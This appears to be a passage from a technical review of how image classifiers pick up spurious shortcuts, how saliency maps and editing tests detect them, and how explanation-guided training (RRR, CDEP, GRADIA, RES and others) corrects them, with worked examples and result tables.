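Other searches start from the network's internal features. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers judged whether each of five such features per class belonged to the object or was spurious, across 232 ImageNet classes. They judged at least one feature spurious in 93 of the classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, they judged all five features spurious.

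These judgements show that a feature lies outside the object, but such a feature can be harmless. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a feature harmful only if it can make the network predict the class when the object is absent. For each class, they looked for the main ways the training images differ in the network's last layers and kept ten candidate features. One person reviewed all the candidates in about 13 hours, a second person checked the results, and 322 features in 233 classes remained.

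They then repeated the second diagnostic step with real photographs that showed a feature without the object, so that no artificial patches from editing could affect the result. Four classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder was fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. The classifiers also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

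To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's probability for a class such as "hummingbird" separates real hummingbirds from empty feeders. The mean AUC was 0.80 for a ConvNeXt-L network trained only on the usual ImageNet classes, and 0.91 for a version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes. Each photograph had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores are better for comparing classifiers than for estimating how often an ordinary picture of a feeder would mislead one.

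*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* gives a cheaper way to find suspicious images. It removes one token at a time from a vision transformer's input and records the drop in confidence. One of its two scores is

largest drop from a token outside the object's box / largest drop from a token inside it

A value above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box. High scores flagged images in which the transformers relied on watermarks. But among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest average scores for all three transformers, mostly because such objects can be tiny. Other high scores came from badly drawn boxes, such as one around a few plants in a field of rapeseed. A high score is therefore a reason to carry out the other checks, since in some of the flagged images the annotation is at fault instead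 of the model.

*SpurLens* (2025) searches for shortcuts in models that handle both images and text, and it doesn't need saliency maps. A language model suggests 32 features that might accompany each class, and SpurLens compares how well the model being tested recognises the object with and without them. For the tench, a freshwater fish, reeds made a difference of 22 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that shortcuts are also widespread in models that learn from unlabelled images. Developers often use these models as the starting point for classifiers, so shortcuts can enter a classifier before it is trained on any labels.

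### When nobody knows the shortcut in advance

Published examples of saliency maps exposing a shortcut can give too favourable an impression of the maps, because often somebody already suspected the shortcut. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't suspect one. They imagine an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

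The team used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a signal in the training images of one class, such as the stage before puberty. The signal was a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a classifier had learned the signal, they defined a spurious score. If the signal goes with class j,

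spurious score = P(classifier picks j after the signal is added | it did not pick j before)

Suppose a classifier puts 200 untagged hand X-rays into classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty". Its score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score is the result of running the pasting test on a whole set of images, and anyone with a signal to try can compute it for any classifier.

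They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There were three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious classifier's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two classifiers' maps of an image without the tag. A high value is bad, because the spurious classifier then looks normal to anyone without tagged images.
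- The false-alarm measure compares the two classifiers' maps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal classifier then appears to use the tag. A variant compares the normal classifier's map with the ideal map of the tag.

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
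| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first and last rows are the most informative to compare, because both compare a map with the same ideal. Input gradients scored 0.65 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that did not, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could hardly tell the two apart. On the dog photographs, input gradients marked the tag more clearly for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Pasting the tag into other images separates the classifiers far better, since one scores above 0.85 and the other below 0.1.

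The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. But a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the two classifiers' maps did differ on untagged images. This difference may not help the engineer, who has no normal classifier for comparison, and two normal networks might differ as much.

Input gradients on hand X-rays had a known-signal score of only 0.21 for the blurred background. The score may be low partly because a speckled gradient map cannot look much like a mask of the whole background. The paper's appendix also lists 0.70 for what seems to be the same comparison under another name, so the exact figure is uncertain.

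The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not the blur. Testing other concepts, such as the wrist bones, did not reveal a problem. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image and a spurious classifier, more of the top-ranked training images had tags, but the user had to know to choose a tagged image.

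Finally, 200 people used these explanations to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team warned some of them about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
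|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious classifiers conclusively. The explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The median fell below 3 only for participants who had both a warning and TCAV. Half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so experienced auditors might do better, although the similarity scores suggest that the maps would give them little useful information.

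Adebayo and colleagues recommend using maps to confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. The user should compute them for images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class associated with it. The horse tag suits this approach because it was visible in the images Lapuschkin and colleagues examined and could be cut out. The recommendation also implies that unremarkable maps are weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts, especially if none of the images contain the feature it relies on.

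### Shortcuts with no place on the map

Some shortcuts, unlike a blurred background, don't occupy a particular region of the picture. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports that both convolutional networks and transformers learn shortcuts based on spatial frequencies, meaning coarse or fine patterns of detail spread across the picture. These shortcuts do not always hurt performance on test sets that differ from the training data, so a developer who finds one still has to check whether it works on other data.

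Some shortcuts are invisible in the photograph as well. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixel values. They gave each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, recompressed a chosen share of its training images with that setting and used random settings for the rest. The networks learned to recognise the compression, so as the share grew large they did worse on the original test images but better on test images compressed by the same rule.

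The natural link between class and compression is much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047 in the usual ImageNet training set and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were still more sensitive to compression traces, although small differences in training may have contributed. Training on the larger dataset, which reduced classifiers' dependence on bird feeders, may therefore have increased their dependence on compression.

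A heatmap cannot single out a trace that covers every pixel, but the editing step still works if the edit covers the whole image. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by finding the labelled images most similar to it in the network's internal features. In one run, the labelled images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all the others had a different one. In a second run, they reversed this. The pictures' content was the same in both runs, so any difference in accuracy came from the compression.

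## Retraining with a penalty on irrelevant pixels

If editing the image confirms that a classifier relies on something like a hospital tag, the developer can retrain it with an explanation loss, an added term that penalizes the classifier for relying on the tag's pixels. Researchers call this explanation-guided learning because it uses explanations or human masks as well as labels. Many such methods build on *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR; Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017).

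### The RRR loss

A person first marks the irrelevant pixels. In the formula, A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 if not. P_nk is the probability the network assigns to class k for image n, and y_nk is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log P_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log P_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The λ₁ term takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the input and sums its squares over the marked pixels. The λ₂ term is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights θ small. Adding the same function of the input to every class score can distort a gradient map, but it doesn't affect the λ₁ penalty because it cancels out in the log-probabilities.

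Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels instead, but decided against it because nobody knows how large those gradients should be, and in many models they are rightly small when the network is confident. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since people may mark them imprecisely. An image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so the developer does not have to mark every image.

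Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by accuracy on a validation set, but if the validation images contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it may score higher than one that doesn't. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the penalty outweighed the cross-entropy so heavily that the network did no better than guessing.

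### An example with two features

Take a classifier with two inputs, a true feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

Suppose training has produced w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, and both inputs are 1. The sum in the exponent is 4, so p = 0.982. If the true class is the one with probability p, the cross-entropy is only 0.018. The summed log-probability is log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the shortcut is

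(1 − p)w₂ − p w₂ = (1 − 2p)w₂ = −0.964 × 3 = −2.89

The penalty is λ₁ times the square of this gradient, or 8.36λ₁. With w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0, the prediction and cross-entropy remain 0.982 and 0.018, but the penalty is zero. The sum of squared weights rises from 10 to 16, which adds little to the loss when λ₂ is 0.0001, the value Ross and colleagues used.

When the shortcut reverses, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the original classifier gives p = 0.119 and misclassifies the input, while the corrected one still gives p = 0.982.

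The penalty has no effect on images where the network is undecided, because at p = 0.5 the factor (1 − 2p) is zero and the gradient vanishes whatever the weights are. With the example's original weights, this happens at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1/3, even though the shortcut has three times the weight of the true feature. The penalty works well on confident predictions, where the gradient of log p alone would be only (1 − p) × 3 = 0.054. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class and found the two versions comparable, with the sum slightly more stable.

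### Why training needs a gradient of a gradient

To reduce the penalty, the training program has to know how the input gradient would change with each weight. It therefore differentiates a quantity that is itself a derivative. In the example,

∂/∂w₂ [(1 − 2p)w₂] = (1 − 2p) − 2p(1 − p)x₂w₂ = −1.07

The penalty changes with w₂ at a rate of 2 × (−2.89) × (−1.07) = 6.19, so training lowers w₂. The same calculation for w₁, the weight of the true feature, gives 0.61. The penalty therefore pushes w₁ down too, because a less confident prediction has a smaller gradient. This side effect fades as w₂ approaches zero.

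In a deep network, the program runs one backward pass to get the input gradient, stores the steps of that calculation, and then differentiates through them. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues measured the added time and memory on a small digit classifier. RRR increased the time for one pass through the training images from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds and peak memory from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. The extra memory becomes a problem in larger networks, and when they applied RRR to VGG-16, they could process only 16 images at a time.

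### The decoy experiments

To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues made a dataset called Decoy MNIST. Each image is a handwritten digit with a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner. In the training images the square's shade is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images the shade is random.

A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits. On the decoy version, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Retraining with the squares marked as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits. A second experiment added four irrelevant flower measurements to a table of breast cancer measurements. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the team removed the flower columns from the test data, but after training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with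 or without them.

An experiment on tiny images tested how many masks the method needs. Either the corner pixels or three pixels at the top were enough to identify the class, and networks trained normally always used the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network use the top pixels instead, but this took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the images. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks were enough.

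When nobody knows which pixels to mark as irrelevant, the paper proposes training a series of networks. The program marks the pixels with the largest gradients in one network as irrelevant for the next, and an expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy for ordinary digits. The expert's choice matters because some later networks went back to using the squares.

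### GradMask and contextual decomposition

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to medical scans in which someone has outlined the lesion. Everything outside the outline counts as irrelevant. The simple version penalises the gradient of the output for "unhealthy", and the "contrast" version uses the difference between the two outputs:

penalty = ‖ ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x × (1 − x_seg) ‖₂

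Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy", and x_seg is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. Simpson and colleagues argue that a feature changing both outputs equally does not help separate the classes, so it needs no penalty. If the outputs are class scores, the shortcut's gradient in the two-feature example is w₂ = 3 and no longer shrinks as p approaches 0.5.

They tested the contrast version on small training sets of 64 or 128 images, with 20 runs for each task:

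| Task | AUC without penalty | AUC with GradMask |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Pancreas tumour | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Heart | 0.864 | 0.877 |
| Brain tumour | 0.826 | 0.798 |

The paper's summary mentions gains of 1% to 3% but not the loss on brain tumours, which is larger than any of the gains. The team also chose these training-set sizes after trying several and seeing where an improvement first appeared. The results therefore only weakly support penalising everything outside a lesion.

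Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with a measure called contextual decomposition, and named their method CDEP. At each layer, contextual decomposition splits the output into a part β that comes from a chosen region and a part γ for everything else. It carries both parts forward until they add up to the class score. In the two-feature example, the shortcut's β is 3 × 1 = 3 and γ is 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 4. The loss compares β with a target value t for each chosen region S of each image:

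L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_n Σ_S |β(x_n, S) − t(x_n, S)|

The target is zero for a region that should not matter. Since β comes from a forward pass, training does not need a gradient of a gradient. On the small digit network, CDEP still used more memory than RRR and was slower, taking 17.1 seconds per pass through the data. CDEP saves time and memory when the developer retrains only the last layers of a large network, because the program can then skip the gradients of the earlier layers.

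The main test was on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to draw masks. The team then retrained the last layers of VGG-16. The table gives the AUC and the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the malignant lesions and raises few false alarms:

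| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but leaving the patched images out of training achieved much of the same improvement without a penalty. The comparison also puts RRR at a disadvantage, because memory limits prevented the team from trying many settings for it. No malignant lesion had a patch, so neither test set includes the dangerous case, in which a patch leads the classifier to label a malignant lesion benign. Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions would have tested this.

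The penalty also did not stop the network from using a shortcut that nobody had marked. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measuring tool in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network had learned to use these tools as a cue.

CDEP's clearest advantage was on a shortcut that was not confined to one region of the image. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test set. Networks trained on labels alone or with RRR scored 0.2% on the test set. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. *Learning to Look* (2025) raised this to 64.9% with a loss that pulls the saliency map towards a target region.

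### The interactive loop

All of these methods assume that the masks already exist. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe explanatory interactive learning, which collects them during training:

1. The program selects an image, and the classifier predicts its label.
2. The program shows a person the prediction and a map.
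3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the map marks something irrelevant, the person marks the error.
4. The program adds the correction to the training data and retrains the classifier.

The loop repeats until the classifier is good enough or the person runs out of time. The program can use a correction as a mask for RRR, or it can make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked pixels randomised and the label unchanged. On a decoy version of Fashion MNIST, simulated corrections raised test accuracy from 48% to 82% with one counterexample per image and to 85% with three. RRR also reached 85%.

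Their main study was about a disease of sugar beet. Biologists cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient gel called agar and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A convolutional network told infected discs from healthy ones with a balanced accuracy of 99%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.)

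The team found this suspiciously high, because many infected discs had no visible spots. Grad-CAM maps, grouped with a version of SpRAy, showed that the network relied on the leaf in healthy samples but on the agar in infected ones, even where spots were visible. The agar reflected light differently around infected leaves. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the team marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They then retrained the network with an RRR penalty on the gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses.

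Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell to 95%, and the maps moved to the leaf and often to the spots. To check whether the network had changed as well, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images with a uniform filling:

| Background filling | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

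The corrected network did better with both fillings, which is direct evidence that it relied less on the agar. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the original network's score depends heavily on the filling. The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the unnatural backgrounds may themselves have lowered its score.

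The correction did not fully work for a second network, which received only the red, green and blue wavelengths. The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable maps in every run. They suggest that these three wavelengths contain too little information about the disease for the network to classify images without using the background.

The study tests the retraining step more than the interaction, because the physiologist made a single decision, which the team applied to every image. The team chose λ₁ by looking at the maps, so the improved maps are weaker evidence of a correction than the results with new backgrounds. The team also retrained a network on the horse pictures with the copyright tag. The map stopped marking the tag, while accuracy over five classes fell from 78% to 73%. The paper does not report a test with the tag removed or pasted elsewhere.

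A separate study with 106 people measured trust in a simulated classifier that improved as they watched. Everyone saw the same predictions, but people who saw explanations based on a wrong rule trusted the classifier less than those who saw correct explanations or none. Correct explanations did not significantly raise overall trust compared with no explanations.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran six methods on the two decoy datasets and on the skin lesions. Besides RRR, CDEP and counterexamples, they included RRR with Grad-CAM in place of the input gradient. RBR instead penalises influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training image would alter the network. HINT rewards maps for covering the right region. The table gives test accuracy and the training time on Decoy MNIST:

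| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion MNIST | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 s |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 s |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 s |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 s |

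Every method worked on the decoy digits, so that test is too easy to show which works best. None of them improved accuracy on the skin lesions, a test for which Friedrich and colleagues had removed the images with patches.

The skin-lesion maps did change. These figures are the share of the patch area that each kind of map highlighted:

| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
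| Labels only | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| RRR | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| CDEP | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |

After a classifier was trained with a Grad-CAM penalty, its Grad-CAM map almost never highlighted the irrelevant patch, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it. A developer who checked only with Grad-CAM would have overestimated how well the penalty had worked. It is better to check with a kind of map that was not used in training.

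Friedrich and colleagues count the cleaner maps as a success even without a gain in accuracy, but results in their appendix cast doubt on this. The ordinary network scored 93.0% on a test set with patches in the benign images, 4.6 points higher than on a set with the same malignant images and no patches. This gap should have narrowed if RRR had reduced the network's reliance on patches, but it widened to 6.1 points. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the gap was 3.9 points, only slightly smaller than the ordinary network's.

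The team also tested each method with useless masks, which marked neither the digit nor the square. A method that works by following the masks should gain little from these. On Decoy MNIST, RRR gained 3.3 points with useless masks and 19.9 with correct ones. CDEP gained 17.8 and 18.2, so almost all of its improvement was unrelated to which pixels the masks marked. The penalty may have restrained the network in some more general way. The skin-lesion experiment had no such control, so it is unclear whether CDEP's result there came about in the same way.

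RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy squares, and masks covering half of each square worked about as well as full masks. Counterexamples required many more corrections, and when they altered only half of the square, the gain fell from 20 points to 6.7. All the methods except CDEP and RBR also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut over 50 passes through the data.

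### Newer comparisons

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, identify a weakness in penalising the gradient at the training image alone. A network can make its output flat around that image and still respond to larger changes. The flat function described earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is an example at x = 2. Their method, R4, looks for the largest gradient within a distance ε of the image while changing only the marked pixels:

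penalty = λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖A × ∂f(x + A × ξ)/∂x‖₂

If ε is greater than 1 in this example, the search reaches the slope below x = 1 and finds a gradient of 1. Finding the exact maximum is impractical in a real network, so one version of R4 tries random changes and keeps the one that gives the largest gradient, another searches step by step for a change that gives a large gradient, and a third calculates an upper bound on the gradient.

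The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever group of images the classifier handles worst:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| RRR with gradients averaged over noisy copies | 85.3% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| R4, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| R4, upper bound | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

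On the skin lesions, RRR improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. The penalty in the two-feature example also reduced the weight of the true feature. With R4's upper bound, average accuracy rose to 85.4%. On the plant data, RRR's results had a standard deviation of about 21 points between runs, compared with 1 point for the upper bound.

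In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) report a less favourable result. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background associated with the class, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared losses that constrain the saliency map, including a penalty on gradients outside the clothing, with training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing.

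When the shortcut no longer matched the class, the losses on the map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, while the clothing-only copies raised it by up to 4.8. The losses on the map improved plausibility more than the copies did. They increased the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 points, though the gains were smaller and less consistent in occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps than in gradient maps. The averages include weak shortcuts, which left little to correct. But Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each loss by accuracy on the shifted test set, an advantage that a developer would rarely have.

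The networks were also tested on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on clothing-only copies most consistently made the networks rely more on the clothing, especially for the square and for strong background shortcuts. Neither approach dealt reliably with the tint, because it also colours the clothing and a background mask cannot separate the two.

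## Retraining maps to match regions drawn by people

The RRR penalty makes a classifier less sensitive to pixels that a person has ruled out, but it doesn't tell the classifier where the evidence is. Other methods try to do both. A person draws a human mask over the relevant region, and the explanation loss measures how far the saliency map is from the mask:

L = cross-entropy + λ × distance(map, mask)

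Training can lower this loss only if the map is differentiable, which means that the program can calculate how a change in each of the network's weights would change each value in the map. Grad-CAM maps and input gradients are differentiable, but maps from LIME and RISE are not.

*Human-AI Interactive and Continuous Sensemaking* (2021) presents an early version called HAICS. People use a browser tool to correct the classifier's maps by scribbling on them. HAICS then applies cross-entropy to the map, treating each pixel's score as the probability that the pixel is relevant and the scribbles as the right answers. The paper reports a significant gain in accuracy on one set of real images.

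### Deciding which maps to correct

Drawing masks is slow, so Gao and colleagues used their Reasonability Matrix to decide which images needed one. Their method, GRADIA, has a separate part of the loss for each of three cells of the matrix:

L = P₀ + [αP₁ + (1 − α)A₁] + [βP₂ + (1 − β)A₂] + [γP₃ + (1 − γ)A₃]

Each P is a cross-entropy loss, each A is a map loss, and P₀ is computed on the original training images. Group 1 contains correct predictions with unreasonable maps, group 2 contains incorrect predictions with unreasonable maps, and group 3 contains incorrect predictions with reasonable maps. The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Group 1's predictions are already correct, so a developer can set α below 0.5 to give the map loss more weight.

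The map loss is the absolute difference between the mask and a Grad-CAM map rescaled to 0–1. Gao and colleagues found the squared difference more sensitive to annotators' errors, because it could be high along the masks' borders.

They trained a ResNet-50 to label 3,500 photographs as showing a man or a woman, and one annotator judged its maps for 750 validation images. The classifier was wrong about 119 of these images, and 232 had unreasonable maps. Since 56 images had both faults, the annotator drew 295 masks in all. The team then fine-tuned the classifier in four ways and tested each version on another 750 images:

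| Masks used in fine-tuning | Accuracy | Correct, with a reasonable map | All reasonable maps | Mean IoU | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 0.23 | 2.82 |
| 119, for incorrect predictions | 82.5% | 60.8% | 72.4% | 0.32 | 3.68 |
| 232, for unreasonable maps | 81.9% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 0.34 | 3.81 |
| All 295 | 82.9% | 69.1% | 81.6% | 0.36 | 3.97 |

The maps improved greatly, but the classifier labeled only six more of the 750 images correctly, which is not a statistically significant gain. The table also can't show whether the matrix is a good way to choose images, because each row uses more masks than the one above it. A fair test would compare 232 masks for images chosen with the matrix to 232 masks for images chosen at random.

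Retraining hardly changed the number of incorrect predictions (134 before, 128 after), but the number of those with reasonable maps rose from 33 to 94, or from 25% to 73%. A simple explanation is that retraining moved the maps onto the person whether or not the prediction was right. Gao and colleagues suspect that some maps had shrunk until they no longer contained anything recognisable, but an annotator following their rules should have called such a map unreasonable.

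The correction makes the maps less useful as a warning that the classifier may be wrong. Before the correction, the classifier was right on 90% of the images with a reasonable map and 75% of the others. Afterwards, the figures were 85% and 75%.

GRADIA improved accuracy more when there were few training images. In a separate test with a smaller network and a mask for every image, it raised the AUC by 7.7% with one training image per class, 5.8% with five, 3.3% with ten and 1.9% with fifty. A mask probably helps most when the network has too few examples to learn which part of the image the label refers to. With larger training sets, the benefit may disappear unless there is a shortcut to correct. Dembinsky and colleagues found no noteworthy gain in accuracy from any of their losses on images without a shortcut.

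### Three faults in hand-drawn masks

GRADIA treats the mask as correct at every pixel. In *RES*, Gao and colleagues give three reasons why it isn't. People draw inexact boundaries, which cut off parts of the object or include some background. They also leave out relevant regions, because they tend to stop once they've marked enough to justify the label. In one nature photograph, the annotator circled some wildflowers but missed another. Finally, a mask contains only ones and zeros, while a saliency map has a continuous range of scores.

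The loss in *RES* has a remedy for each. Let H be 1 where a person marked a pixel as relevant, −1 where they marked it as irrelevant and 0 where they marked nothing. M is the saliency map, and T(M) is 1 where the map reaches a threshold a and −1 elsewhere. S is a smoothed copy of the mask, and d is a measure of distance. The program calculates both parts of the loss only over pixels where H is not 0:

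explanation loss = max(0, ‖T(M) − H‖ − α) + d(M, S)

Restricting the loss to marked pixels deals with missing regions, because the loss doesn't penalize the classifier for using a flower that the annotator overlooked. The smoothing deals with inexact boundaries by giving pixels near an outline a value between 0 and 1. The RES-G version uses a fixed blur, and the RES-L version learns the smoothing filters during training. The first part of the loss deals with the difference between binary masks and continuous maps by penalizing a score only if it is on the wrong side of the threshold. It also doesn't penalize a total discrepancy smaller than the tolerance α.

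Suppose an image has four pixels, with map scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. The annotator marked the first two as relevant and the last as irrelevant but overlooked the third, which shows a flower. GRADIA would compare the map with a mask of 1, 1, 0, 0, for a total difference of 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4. The overlooked flower accounts for 0.6 of this, so training would push its score down. *RES* skips that pixel. With a threshold of 0.25, the two relevant pixels score above the threshold and the irrelevant one scores below it, so the first part of the loss is zero. If the smoothed mask is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 at those three pixels, the second part is 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, and training only has to raise the second pixel's score.

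The program chooses the threshold that puts as many marked pixels as possible on the correct side. A sharp threshold has no useful gradient, so during training the program replaces it with a steep hyperbolic tangent, which is an S-shaped curve.

Two of the remedies have drawbacks. If people mark only the relevant parts of an image, this loss doesn't stop the map from spreading over everything else, so annotators have to mark irrelevant regions too. With the learned smoothing, training adjusts the filters and the classifier together to lower the same loss, so it can lower the loss partly by changing the target to fit the map.

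Gao and colleagues tested *RES* on the gender task and on telling nature from city, with 100 training images for each. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | Gender: accuracy | Gender: IoU | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES-G | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
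| RES-L | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

The two versions of *RES* had the best accuracy and IoU on both tasks. Three people who rated the maps from 1 to 5 also preferred those from RES, with mean ratings of 4.40 for RES-G and 4.35 for RES-L, compared with 3.79 for the classifier trained on labels alone. The learned filters gave no clear advantage over the simple blur.

The IoU improved in different ways on the two tasks. With RES-L on the gender task, the share of the highlighted area that lay inside the human mask rose from 53% to 76%, so the maps became better aimed. On the scenes, the maps mostly became larger. They covered 88% of the human mask, up from 61%, while the share of the highlighted area inside the mask fell slightly, from 90% to 86%.

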